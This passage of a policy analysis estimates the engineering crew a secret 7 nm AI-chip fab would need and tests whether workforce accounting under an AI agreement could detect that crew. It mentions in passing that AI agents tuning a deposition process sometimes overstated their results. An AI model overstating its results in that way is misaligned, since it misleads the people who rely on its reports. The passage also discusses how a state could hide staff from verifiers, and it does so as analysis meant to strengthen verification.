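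These costs also give a rough estimate of the labour needed for recipe tuning. The expert's $105,000 corresponds to 84 recipes in 21 batches, or a month's work at one batch per working day. If we assume a 7 nm process has 200 distinct plasma recipes, tuning each once would take about 17 engineer-years. Tuning each five times, because earlier steps keep changing, would take about 80. Either figure is a small fraction of the 1,550 to 3,100 engineer-years estimated for SMIC. Most of the effort must go into making the steps work together and finding out why dies fail, so software that only tuned recipes would not shrink a development crew much.

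Researchers have since made the tuning far more efficient, at least in simulation. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, trained a small model to work backwards from the desired etch to a recipe. It met the target in five attempts, compared with at least 20 for an expert working with an algorithm and 84 for a senior engineer. But the human figures come from the Lam game, while the new method was tested in a simulation that used synthetic data. The method also needs a pre-trained emulator of the machine, and a fab with a new process has little data to train one.

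Language models have general knowledge of chemistry and physics, which the 2023 algorithms lacked. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) asked agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both now more than a year old, to set up atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one atomic layer at a time. The agents knew nothing about the particular chemicals. In a simulated reactor, they needed between 5 and 26 samples on average and almost always reported success, but they sometimes overstated the result. On a slow process with a poor initial guess, the GPT-5 agent stopped at settings that gave on average 86% of the full growth.

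*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) automated the tuning of photomask corrections, which matters especially without EUV lithography. Light blurs fine patterns, so engineers compensate by distorting the shapes on the mask, following a recipe that can run to thousands of lines. A language-model agent edited these recipes using commercial lithography software and recorded the effect of each edit. After ten trials per layout, the average worst error in edge position fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nm on one layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 nm on another. Bayesian optimisation barely improved on the starting point. The model was small enough to run on four H100s on site, so a secret programme could use something similar without any outside supplier noticing. However, the study used simulated printing of 45 nm-class patterns and did not test the multiple exposures of a 7 nm process.

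There is less evidence from physical machines. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a Claude-based agent write recipes for a sputtering machine, which coats a surface with atoms knocked off a solid target. The goal was 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick. The agent based its first two recipes on the laboratory's recorded deposition rates, and the resulting mirrors were about 20% too thick. After it received measurements of those mirrors, the error fell to 2.3%, and after one more round it fell to 0.8%.

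The agent still relied on people, who loaded the machine, made every measurement and amended the agent's instructions seven times, in three cases to add process knowledge missing from the records. In one run the operator forgot to load a sample, and the agent, unable to detect this, completed every step on an empty holder. The experiment scored only four mirrors, and the lead author owns the company that sells the control software. A two-material mirror is also much simpler to make than a chip with a thousand steps.

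### How hard a limit is tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is skill that engineers have not written down and often could not. Grunewald and Phenicie list it as an input to chipmaking, "gained with years of experience", separate from patents, documents and other knowledge that a state could license or steal. If tacit knowledge can only pass from person to person, a secret fab needs some minimum number of people who have done the work before.

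TSMC owned every document about its 4 nm process and still moved people across the Pacific, which supports this view. The sputtering experiment shows on a small scale why documents fall short. The laboratory's page of deposition rates did not cover the material pair in question, the best earlier sample had no surviving script or log, and somebody had attached one data file to the wrong sample. Carbon was depositing 30% faster than the record implied. Penkov and colleagues treat reading such an archive as a separate task. An archive stolen from a real fab would be thousands of times larger and would describe somebody else's machines.

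But the same experiment is also evidence against a hard floor. Two rounds of measurement corrected the bad record without help from anyone who remembered the true rate. In the Lam game, first-year engineers spent about twice as much as veterans, a modest penalty for a state that cares little about cost. Written rules can also pass on some experience. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, a person tuning film growth by hand, one setting at a time, took 58 runs to come close to an optimiser's best result. According to Penkov and colleagues, a person who then followed rules drawn from the optimiser's data beat the optimiser, scoring 163 against 182 on a measure of disorder where lower is better.

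All of this evidence concerns single steps, where experience mostly saves time and wafers, and a state can supply both. It is harder to learn how the whole sequence behaves, such as which of forty earlier steps to suspect when a wire fails, or which measurement to distrust. The small fab would have the most trouble relearning this because its full cycles are slow and it has few wafers. No published experiment has asked an AI system, or a team of novices with good documents, to bring up a complete process of hundreds of steps. Until one does, any claim about whether AI can replace engineers with whole-process experience is a guess.

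Defectors are the most reliable substitute for a domestic workforce. Someone who has spent years integrating a 7 nm process knows things that documents omit, and can direct many less experienced people. A secret fab therefore probably does need some veterans, but only a few dozen. Two for each of the eight production areas, eight for integration and six for yield would make 30. Having 60 would cover illness, departures and disagreements about what is wrong with the process.

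### Crew sizes for the two cases

A reasonable central estimate for a transfer is 150 engineers. This includes 60 process engineers, twice as many as in the operating crew, so that each area has someone on site for most of the day and night. The other 90 are 40 equipment engineers to install and match the machines, 20 integration engineers, and 30 yield engineers and test staff. Rapidus also had around 150 engineers on its pilot line when it started up, though this may be a coincidence. The low estimate of 100 assumes that software does much of the retuning and mask correction and that the machines are the same models as in the declared fab. If the machines differ, or if the state insists on full cover at all hours, 300 is more likely.

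The estimates for development from scratch come from the SMIC arithmetic. The low estimate is 1,550 engineer-years over five years, or about 300 people. The high estimate is 3,100 engineer-years over two years, or about 1,500 people. A middle estimate of 2,300 engineer-years over three years requires just under 800 people.

| Case | Engineers: low | Engineers: central | Engineers: high | Time to a usable yield |
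|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a working 7 nm-class process | 100 | 150 | 300 | 6 to 12 months |
| Developing one from scratch | 300 | 800 | 1,500 | 2 to 5 years |

These totals include the 75 to 100 engineers who stay on to run the fab. On the central estimates, technicians, operators and plant staff add about 185 people, which brings peak employment to roughly 335 for a transfer and close to 1,000 for development from scratch. The ranges for development from scratch are based on one letter and a guessed share, and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

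A state with a declared 7 nm fab would have no reason to develop the secret fab's process from scratch. China could send 30 to 60 SMIC veterans to lead the transfer of SMIC's process and fill the remaining posts with good engineers who have worked on older ones. The verifier should plan for a development crew of 100 to 300 in such a country, and 300 to 1,500 in a country without an advanced chip industry.

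## The people outside the cleanroom

Moving a working 7 nm-class process into a secret fab would take about 335 people inside the building at peak staffing. Other people would have to build the fab, install and repair its machines, supply its materials and turn its dies into finished accelerators. Many of them could do their work without learning its purpose.

Someone knows the fab's purpose if they know that it makes AI chips and that the state is hiding it from the other parties. A pipe fitter who recognises a chip fab but assumes the government has declared it counts as seeing only part of the work. There seems to be no published estimate of how many people in such a programme would know its purpose, so the split here is a judgement about what each job reveals.

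### Builders and fitters

The best-documented construction site, TSMC's in Arizona, had nearly 12,000 trade workers a day when its second fab reached full height, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab*. I-Connect007 reported that the two fabs were to make over 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. A fab with a capacity of 500 wafers a month would need more than the 120 builders that scaling by output would suggest, because even a tiny fab needs a water plant, an exhaust system and a pipe for every gas.

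The number of tools is a better guide. Scaling up the simulated fab used to estimate the operating crew gives roughly 3,900 tools for the two Arizona fabs, compared with 105 for the secret one. Reducing 12,000 workers in the same proportion gives about 320. The total over the whole project would be higher because of turnover. NIST, the US standards agency, expects more than 20,000 individual construction jobs over the life of a somewhat larger version of the Arizona project. If turnover were similar, about 540 people would work on the secret fab at some point. A state that converted an existing cleanroom might need half as many.

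Builders are needed in the year or two before the first wafer, and few would have to know the fab's purpose. The more specialised fitters would recognise a chip fab. TSMC's job advertisement *Construction Process Piping Technician*, for example, is for technicians to install and maintain process piping, and anyone with that job knows what the pipes are for. But a fab making car chips uses much the same piping, so car chips would be a plausible cover story. Perhaps ten site managers and designers would need to know more.

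### Installers and service engineers

In 2023 TSMC was seeking visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers to help finish its first Arizona fab, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Fortune (2023). TSMC said it had reached a critical phase involving its most advanced equipment and needed skilled people for a limited time, according to Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction*. If that fab had half of the 3,900 tools, the same ratio of engineers to tools would give 27 specialists for 105 tools.

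A direct count of the work gives a similar number. If four people take six weeks to install each tool, 105 tools take 2,520 person-weeks, which is 65 people for nine months. The development crew already includes 40 equipment engineers who install and match machines, so the fab would need about 25 more. Each team could install its machine and leave, believing it had worked on an extension to a declared fab.

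Once production begins, the fab's 70 maintenance technicians would do the routine work, but some repairs need specialists like those toolmakers employ. Two or three for each of the eight production areas would be about 20 people. They would return repeatedly to work on the site's most advanced machines, so they would have to know its purpose or would soon work it out.

### When foreign toolmakers withdraw

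Chinese fabs have already lost some foreign service. In October 2022, the United States restricted the sale of chipmaking tools to advanced Chinese fabs and the help Americans could give them. In response, American toolmakers pulled support staff from virtually all the Chinese foundries they served, including SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022). YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could beforehand, but Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that nobody knew whether its own engineers could install or repair them.

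The fabs kept running, and SMIC brought its 7 nm-class process into volume production the following year. In November 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that fabs that had lost service from some of ASML's peers were still operating normally. He added that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, somebody else would immediately take over under another brand (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*).

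Fouquet has an interest in saying so. ASML earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and it opposes the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress whose Senate version would ban such servicing. The experience since 2022 is also weaker evidence for lithography than for other steps, because Chinese fabs have had to manage without the makers of their etching and deposition tools, while ASML has mostly kept servicing its lithography machines there.

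Lithography machines are hard to maintain, even for the company that built them. ASML's PAS 5500 machines date from the early 1990s, and nearly all of them are still in use. ASML's *Strategic report* describes keeping them running by redesigning obsolete electronics, recovering lost documents and reverse-engineering parts, partly because the engineers who knew the machines are retiring. ASML also has 5,100 suppliers, a network that no secret programme could copy. But a secret fab needs its machines for only about three years, including the start-up period, and could strip a second machine for parts. It could also tolerate long repairs, since its lithography machine would be idle most of the time.

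A service ban would hurt a secret fab much less than a declared one, because a secret fab could not invite ASML's engineers in anyway. The ban might even help a secret fab. ASML's Chinese service staff now work for a foreign company, which would notice if some of them disappeared. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry, expects a ban to hand the servicing of about 350 machines to a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna. According to Hindustan Times, the same engineer thinks Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff. If it did, the state could take 20 experts from a domestic company.

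The ban would also remove a source of information about the machines. Fouquet argued that ASML knows a machine's condition by servicing it, and @lithos_graphein writes that the machines generate data that even the fabs running them cannot see. ASML would presumably notice if a machine it serviced was moved or stopped sending data, and a verifier could ask for that information as part of an agreement. If ASML withdrew, it would be much easier to lose track of one machine among 350. The engineer opposes the ban and may overstate its harms, but this information would be lost whether or not China learns to build its own lithography machines.

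### Work that a declared company could do

Public headcounts for mask makers, chip designers, packagers and testers are lacking, so the numbers for these groups are planning assumptions.

A chip that needs about 80 exposures needs about 80 photomasks, plus replacements when engineers change a layer. A declared mask shop could make them within its ordinary workload, especially if the secret fab copied a chip already in production. The order would then look like a spare set for a declared fab. Perhaps 20 people would handle it, five of whom would have to know where the masks were going. Inspectors could still catch the order, but only if they counted masks as well as wafers and chips.

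Copying an existing chip also removes most of the design work. Huawei announced the first Ascend 910 in 2019, according to Grunewald and Phenicie, so the main design effort is long finished. About ten designers would adapt the chip to the secret line and help the yield engineers find faults caused by the layout. They could do this from their usual desks. A state might want a new accelerator with smaller dies or more spare cores, but designing one would take a much larger team, probably in the hundreds. The state could present most of that work as an ordinary commercial project.

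An agreement might make it harder to copy an existing chip design. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could examine chip designs and test random samples to confirm that the chips contain any required control mechanism. A state that wanted chips without the mechanism would need design files from before the agreement, or designers who knew why they were removing it.

Suppliers of gases, chemicals and parts would see very little. TSMC's two Arizona fabs were to create 10,000 jobs, 4,500 of them at TSMC. If all the other 5,500 were at suppliers, the secret fab would need 45 supplier jobs at the same ratio of jobs to wafers. In practice, that work would be spread across many people, each spending a small part of their time on it.

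The state could stockpile blank wafers and most spare parts before the agreement began. Photoresist keeps for only about a year, and most of it comes from Japan, so somebody would have to keep buying it. A declared fab could buy it, and could probably record the small amount the secret fab needs as waste.

### Memory, the best case for a stockpile

High-bandwidth memory best shows how a stockpile can replace people. The running example needs 1.25 million stacks. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone sent China about 7 million in the last four weeks before American controls took full effect. At that pace, the programme's whole supply would have arrived in about five days. A state that set those stacks aside would need perhaps five people to buy them, store them and keep them out of official records, and the thousands of people who made them would not have to know about the programme.

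Without a stockpile, the state would depend on CXMT, which was founded only in 2016. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT recruited engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and that foreign toolmakers taught it parts of the process. Even with that help, CXMT has been slow to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Tom's Hardware, it planned to mass-produce HBM3, one of the newer generations of this memory, in 2026 and reportedly sent samples to Huawei. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described CXMT and a smaller Chinese rival, JHICC, as still in early verification. ZDNet Korea reported that mass production within the year was unlikely because CXMT had only enough supplies for sample runs, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

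A secret memory fab would be harder to staff than a secret processor fab. SMIC has a working 7 nm-class process that its engineers could move to a secret site. CXMT has a working process for ordinary memory, but the state would have to develop much of the drilling and stacking that turn memory dies into high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues expect CXMT to send stacking work to separate packaging companies, so even in the declared industry the skills would be split between companies.

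A memory line for the programme would start about 1,400 wafers a month. If it needed the same staff as a processor fab of that size, it would take about 330 people to run and 400 at its peak, excluding stacking staff. Adding it would more than double the secret programme's fab staff, and most of the extra engineers would come from a different speciality. A state would therefore have strong reasons to hoard memory before an agreement or divert it from CXMT afterwards. A verifier who knew how much of the old stockpile remained would know whether the state could avoid hiring these people.

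### Packaging and testing

To finish 125,000 packages in two years, the programme would have to attempt about 156,000, or roughly 215 a day. At twelve parts per package, the line would place about 2,600 parts a day, or little more than a hundred an hour, which a few machines could do. A reasonable crew is 60 people, made up of 20 engineers and 40 others to staff eight posts around the clock. They would start when the first good dies arrived and work until the end.

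One of China's large packaging companies could do the work at a declared site. The programme's 62,500 finished chips a year would be about a tenth of the 653,000 Ascend 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025. Workers who already packaged the 910C would see nothing unusual in packaging more. But inspectors would have good reason to watch these sites closely, because every declared accelerator passes through one.

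How well they could watch is uncertain. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of checking chips from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It deals mainly with tampering, but hidden output presents a similar problem. Inspectors who only compared finished chips with a company's own records could miss dies that entered and left unrecorded. A cautious state would probably still build its own small packaging line, and the totals below assume that it does.

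### Who would know and who would not

In the fab, the development crew's 150 engineers would know the purpose because they study the dies, and about 35 shift leaders, automation staff and managers would know it too. The other 150 people, who are operators, maintenance technicians and plant workers, could be told they were making chips for the military. The table combines these groups with the people outside the cleanroom, assuming that the state copies an existing chip and has stockpiled the memory for it.

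| Group | When needed | Could a stockpile or declared site replace it? | Know the purpose | See only part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab crew at its peak | Start-up and production | No | 185 | 150 |
| Builders and cleanroom fitters | Before the first wafer | Partly, by reusing a building | 10 | 530 |
| Extra tool installers | Before the first wafer | No | 0 | 25 |
| Service specialists | Start-up and production | No, beyond a stock of parts | 20 | 0 |
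| Mask makers | Mostly before production | Yes, a declared mask shop | 5 | 15 |
| Chip designers | Before and during start-up | Yes, a declared chip company | 10 | 0 |
| Memory buyers and storekeepers | Before the agreement | Yes, a stockpile | 5 | 0 |
| Packagers and testers | Production | Yes, at some risk | 20 | 40 |
| Gas, chemical and parts suppliers | Throughout | Yes, both | 0 | 45 |
| Total | | | 255 | 805 |

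About 250 people would know the fab's purpose and about 800 would see only part of the work. The first number is less certain, because operators who spend two years in an unmarked building may well guess what it is, especially if the agreement publishes a list of declared fabs. If everyone who worked regularly in the fab and the packaging line found out, about 445 people would know and 615 would not. The estimate of 800 depends mainly on the number of builders, and would fall by a third if the state used an existing cleanroom.

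Few of these roughly one thousand people belong in a count of missing skilled engineers. Builders, operators and delivery drivers have such common skills that a few hundred absences would not stand out. Designers and mask makers would stay in their declared jobs, and the tool installers would be away for only a few months. That leaves the 150 fab engineers, 20 service specialists and 20 packaging engineers, or 190 people at the peak. Once the process worked, the development crew would shrink to the 75 to 100 engineers who run the fab, and the total would fall to 115 to 140. A secret memory fab would add at least 150 more people at its peak.

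The service specialists are the easiest of these to overlook because toolmakers employ them, so a verifier would also need employment records from ASML, Lam Research and their Chinese competitors. The broker Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, so a growing part of this workforce works for Chinese companies. If foreign toolmakers withdrew and their local staff all changed employers at once, 20 people could drop out of the records with little chance of anyone noticing.

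## The smallest missing crew that workforce accounting can detect

Workforce accounting can notice that 190 engineers are missing only if the ordinary errors in the account are smaller than that.

### Balancing the account

Nuclear inspectors keep a similar account of plutonium. The formula in Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to safeguards software, starts with what came into a plant and subtracts what left it and any growth in the stock inside. Inspectors call the result "material unaccounted for". For engineers, the equivalent over one year is:

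unexplained remainder = last year's engineers + entrants − leavers − engineers found in declared jobs

Entrants include graduates, arrivals from abroad and people who move into chipmaking from other industries. Suppose a country starts the year with 130,000 chip engineers, gains 10,000 and loses 7,000. The verifier expects to find 133,000. If it finds only 131,500 in declared jobs, the remainder is 1,500 people, who could be working in a secret fab or could have emigrated without reporting it.

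Sandia points out that a plutonium balance is never exactly zero, even at an honest plant, because every measurement contains some error. The same is true of a balance of engineers, so the verifier needs the standard error of the remainder, which is roughly how far the remainder typically differs from its true value by chance. If the errors in the separate terms are independent, the standard error of the remainder is the square root of the sum of the terms' squared standard errors.

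The standard error of the remainder depends heavily on whether the counting errors are random, varying from one count to the next, or systematic, repeating each time. Suppose each count of the workforce is off by about 1%, the number of entrants by 500 and the number of leavers by 700. If the 1% error is random, the standard error is about 2,050 engineers. If it is systematic, perhaps because the verifier mistakenly includes the same technicians every year, it almost cancels between the opening and closing counts, and the standard error falls to about 860. The calculations below use 1,300, or 1% of the workforce, which lies between the two.

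A verifier can therefore gain a lot by counting the same way every year. But the yearly balance covers only people who leave declared work after the first count. If a state moved its crew before then, its declared workforce would be smaller in every count, and the balance would show no one missing.

### How many engineers have to be missing

The verifier first sets an alarm line, the remainder above which it will investigate. If errors follow a normal distribution, a line at 1.645 standard errors gives a false alarm in 5% of an honest country's accounts.

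A missing crew of exactly that size would be caught only half the time, because chance errors would push the remainder below the line as often as above it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the crew has to be larger by another 1.645 standard errors:

detection threshold = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error = 3.29 × standard error

The International Atomic Energy Agency once used the same factor for plutonium. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) describes how Marvin Miller of MIT applied it to the Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. With a 1% measurement error and one stocktake a year, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the agency's reckoning. The agency's goal was to detect 8 kg, about 0.1% of the plutonium the plant would handle in a year. A secret crew of 190 would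 be about 0.15% of a workforce of 130,000, so a verifier counting engineers to within 1% would face nearly the same mismatch between measurement error and the amount to be detected.

The 5% figures are a convention, and parties to an AI agreement could choose others. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers proposed its numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency did not adopt them as requirements. Lyman argues that after the attacks of September 2001, inspectors should have accepted more false alarms in exchange for a better chance of detection. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) keeps false alarms at 5% but allows 10% of diversions to go undetected.

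### A count of everyone or a list of names

To calculate a threshold for China, the verifier needs the number of chip engineers there. The South China Morning Post's *China's chip talent pool will lag far behind 789,000 people needed* cites a semi-official survey of more than 2,000 companies, which put employment in the sector at 570,700 at the end of 2021. In the survey's forecast for 2024, chip design accounts for about 41% of the 789,000 people needed. If the same share applied in 2021, about 335,000 people worked in manufacturing and packaging. If 39% of them were scientists and engineers, as in the United States, that gives about 130,000 engineers. This estimate is probably somewhat high, since packaging plants employ fewer engineers than fabs.

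If the standard error is 1%, or 1,300 people, the detection threshold is about 4,300 engineers, more than 20 times the crew in the running example.

Even an error of 1% looks optimistic because published figures differ so widely. Laoyaoba's *China's semiconductor talent supply faces structural imbalance* cites an industry estimate that Chinese chip companies needed 199,300 people in 2022 and that 164,300 were available. If the second number means people already employed, it is less than a third of the survey's total for the year before. Caixin Global's *Chasing Chip Talent to Keep the Boom Alive* (2024) reports the resulting shortage of about 35,000, but a white paper quoted by the Taipei Times (2023) put the shortage at 200,000 for 2023. The studies presumably define the industry differently. An inspectorate with access to payroll records would do much better, but it would first have to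 decide who counts as a chip engineer.

American figures are only a little more consistent. Karsten and Koslosky report that 236,000 people worked in fabrication or made the machines for it in 2023. If 39% of them were engineers, there were 92,000 engineers, and the detection threshold is about 3,000. They also report that 5% of engineering positions were vacant in 2022 and that the industry was short of 7,000 engineers. If those 7,000 are the vacant 5%, the industry had 140,000 engineering positions. Chip designers may account for much of the difference between 92,000 and 140,000.

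A verifier could instead keep a register of named people who have worked on an advanced process. There seems to be no published count of these people in China, but SMIC's size allows a rough estimate. If its production of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below needs staff in proportion to Hunt's large fab, and half of those staff are engineers, those lines employ about 1,900 engineers. SMIC also had 2,403 research and development staff in 2025, although some of them work on older processes for cars and displays. The two groups total about 4,300. Former employees now at toolmakers and other chip companies would add to that, so 5,000 names is a reasonable planning figure for the register.

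If the verifier can account for these people to within 2%, the standard error is 100 and the detection threshold is about 330. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody appears to have tested such a register. A verifier could test the method on years before the agreement began, or on a country that nobody suspects.

The next table shows how both thresholds change with the error rates that the parties accept.

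| False alarms | Crews missed | Standard errors needed | Threshold, count of 130,000 | Threshold, register of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3.97 | 5,200 | 400 |
| 5% | 5% | 3.29 | 4,300 | 330 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.93 | 3,800 | 290 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.49 | 3,200 | 250 |

Tolerating four times as many false alarms lowers the detection threshold by only a quarter. Better data would help far more. To detect a crew of 190 reliably, the verifier needs a standard error of 58 people. That is 1.2% of a register of 5,000, which may be achievable. It is about 0.04% of a count of 130,000 engineers, and no labour survey is close to that precise.

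A register works less well in places with many experienced engineers. TSMC, for example, has 83,825 employees and high turnover, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. If half of those employees are engineers who belong on a register, a 2% error puts the detection threshold at about 2,800, so a few hundred could leave unnoticed.

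### The crew compared with the threshold

The table below compares the thresholds with the crews for the three compute targets. For 10,000 H100-equivalents, the fab needs the same specialists as in the running example but perhaps half as many packaging engineers. For 500,000, the earlier crew estimates imply about 50% more fab engineers, and the table assumes 30 service specialists and 40 packaging engineers. The chance of an alarm is for a single year at peak staffing.

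| H100-equivalents in two years | Engineers missing at peak (range) | Missing once the fab is running | Chance of alarm: count, threshold 4,300 | Chance of alarm: register, threshold 330, whole crew listed | Chance of alarm: register, only veterans listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 180 (130–330) | 105–130 | 7% | 56% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 190 (140–340) | 115–140 | 7% | 60% | 15% |
| 500,000 | 295 (220–520) | 180–220 | 8% | 90% | 23% |

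The general count can barely detect any of the three crews. It raises an alarm 7% or 8% of the time for a country with a secret fab, compared with 5% for an honest country.

The register does much better if it lists everyone in the crew. Every central estimate is below the threshold of 330, but a crew below the threshold can still trigger an alarm if chance errors add to the gap. For the running example, the chance of an alarm is 40% at the low end of the crew range and 96% at the high end.

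In practice, most of the crew would not be on the register, because only the 30 to 60 veterans leading the transfer need to have worked on an advanced process. The last column assumes 60 veterans for the two smaller targets and 90 for the largest. With only 30 veterans, the chance of an alarm would be 9%. Adding engineers from older processes to the register would cover more of the crew, but the register would approach the size of the general count, and the threshold for an alarm would rise.

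Workforce accounting would be about as useful for detecting a fab with a small compute target as one with a large target, because a 7 nm fab making a tenth of the chips needs almost as many engineers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller facilities are harder to find partly because they employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. This holds for data centres, but much less for 7 nm fabs.

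Accounting works best against a country with a small chip industry, because such a country would need a crew of 300 to 1,500 to develop its process from scratch and would have fewer engineers to hide them among. According to JW Insights, chip companies in the Chinese city of Hefei had 32,000 employees in 2023. A country with an industry of that size would have about 12,500 engineers, and at 1% error the smallest missing crew that accounting could detect would be about 410. The central estimate of 800 fab engineers plus 40 service and packaging specialists is about twice that, and would be 7% of the country's chip engineers. The state could recruit some of the crew abroad, though their home countries might then notice that they had left.

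Dividing a large country into regions makes a missing crew easier to detect if the workers all come from one region. If the whole crew of 190 came from Hefei, an account for that city alone would raise an alarm 45% of the time, compared with 7% for the national count. But Sandia cites work by Avenhaus and Jaech, two statisticians of nuclear accounting, showing that smaller accounts do not improve the chance of detecting a loss spread across several of them. If the state took 19 people from each of ten similar regions, each regional account would raise an alarm about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody were missing. Testing ten regions at 5% each would also produce at least one false alarm in 40% of years.

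Regional accounts can still help find people with a rare speciality when they are concentrated in one place. The memory maker CXMT is headquartered in Hefei. A secret memory fab would need at least 150 engineers, many of whom would probably have to come from Hefei.

### What makes the errors larger

A shortage of engineers makes it harder to notice when a crew leaves declared fabs for a secret one. American companies already had thousands of vacant engineering posts in 2022, so a few hundred more would look like part of the shortage.

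People also change careers in waves. DIGITIMES reports that during the Chinese chip boom of 2021 and 2022, start-ups used high salaries to lure process engineers from fabs into chip design. Zeku, a chip-design company owned by the phone maker Oppo, had more than 1,700 employees enrolled in social insurance in 2021, twice as many as a year earlier. A verifier could use such records to see a company grow. Zeku later closed, and its staff dispersed. If all of them had been on the register, losing track of one in five would have exceeded its threshold, but most were probably designers, whom the register would not include.

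Ordinary turnover at a single declared employer can be many times larger than the secret crew. Stock Analysis' *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (HKG:0981)* shows SMIC adding 3,938 employees in 2022, then shrinking by 1,396 in 2023 and 1,037 in 2024. These are net changes, so the number who left was larger, and they include operators and office staff as well as engineers. If the verifier lost track of 100 engineers among all these workers, that error would equal the standard error assumed for the register.

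The number of graduates is a poor guide to the number of new fab engineers. China Daily cites a survey in which more than 70% of 2024 graduates in chip-related subjects hoped to work in design. A verifier who assumed that all graduates join fabs would wrongly count thousands as missing every year. Verifiers therefore need records of graduates' first jobs, at many small employers as well as a few large ones. Hefei's companies, for example, average only 70 employees each.

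Migration is harder to track because a government may not know where people went. CSET estimated in 2022 that 22% of engineers and software developers in the American chip industry were not US citizens, according to Karsten and Koslosky. If the same share applied to 92,000 fabrication engineers, about 20,000 would be noncitizens. If 5% of them went home in a year and nobody recorded it, the account would show 1,000 missing engineers. This error would mostly disappear if both countries belonged to the agreement and shared their records, because people who left one country would be recorded as arriving in the other.

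Military work creates another gap, because a government will not want to show a foreign inspector who makes its radar chips. In the American sample that Karsten and Koslosky studied, the defence contractor BAE Systems was among the employers with the most chip-manufacturing job advertisements, behind Intel and Micron. A government could declare a total without names, but the inspector could not check it, and a state that wanted to hide 190 engineers could add them to that total. The parties could reduce this risk by fixing each state's military allowance when the agreement starts and requiring an explanation for any increase.

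### People who never show up as missing

These errors make an honest country look suspicious. Even a perfectly accurate account can miss a secret fab's crew, because it counts people by job rather than by the skills the fab needs.

A specialist lent to the secret fab for one week in four still has a declared job, so a headcount would not show anyone missing. The verifier could look for lost output at the declared fab, but productivity changes too much from year to year. In 2025, SMIC's monthly capacity, counted in 8-inch wafers, grew by about 111,000 to 1.059 million, according to TrendForce, while its staff grew from about 19,200 to about 20,000. Employees per wafer of capacity therefore fell by around 7%, whereas moving 190 people out full-time would change the ratio by 1%.

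Checking attendance is a better way to detect a missing crew than checking output. Scher and Thiergart propose inspections of declared fabs that include cameras and employee interviews, and they rate such inspections as highly feasible. Inspectors at the gate could notice that a specialist was regularly away, though the specialist might be visiting suppliers or other plants.

A register of experienced engineers does not include graduates whom the programme trains itself. The verifier can account for them only by tracking graduates from university to their first job. Many graduates go into other professions, so their absence from the chip industry is weak evidence of a secret fab. Training them delays the programme but reduces the number of people it takes from declared fabs.

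A state could also withdraw people slowly, so that the number missing in any one year stays well within the normal error. Adding up the numbers missing over several years is the only way to detect this.

Because of these gaps, workforce accounting can show that few listed people have left declared work, but not that a country has no one able to run a secret fab.

### Testing again every year

A verifier that repeats the test each year gets more chances to catch a crew but also more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 5% a year, an honest country has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in three years and a 40% chance in ten. Twenty honest countries under the agreement would produce one false alarm a year on average.

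Suppose the running example's crew is on the register, with 190 people missing in the start-up year and 130 in each of the two production years, and that the account's errors are unrelated from year to year. Testing each year separately then gives an 84% chance of at least one alarm, but also a 14% chance of a false one. A single test on the three-year average has an 83% chance of detection and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, because averaging reduces the standard error from 100 to 58.

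But errors in a workforce account probably repeat from year to year, because someone the verifier failed to trace last year will often be untraceable this year for the same reason. If half of the error variance (the square of the standard error) persists, a verifier using the three-year average detects the crew 58% of the time. Averaging also helps little when the crew includes only 60 veterans who are on the register. The chance of an alarm is then 27%, even if errors are unrelated from year to year.

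Avenhaus and Jaech found that the best test for slow withdrawal ignores the yearly results and draws a single balance over the whole period. Sandia notes that this applies when the verifier does not know the pattern of losses in advance. Suppose the state withdraws 38 people a year from the register, or 190 over five years. Suppose also that the register's standard error for one year is 100, with 80 coming from the opening and closing counts and 60 from that year's entrants and leavers. (The squares of the errors add, so 80 and 60 combine to 100.) Over five years, the accumulated errors in entrants and leavers raise the standard error to 156. One test of the five-year balance detects the loss about 33% of the time. Five yearly tests, made strict enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, detect it only about 13% of the time.

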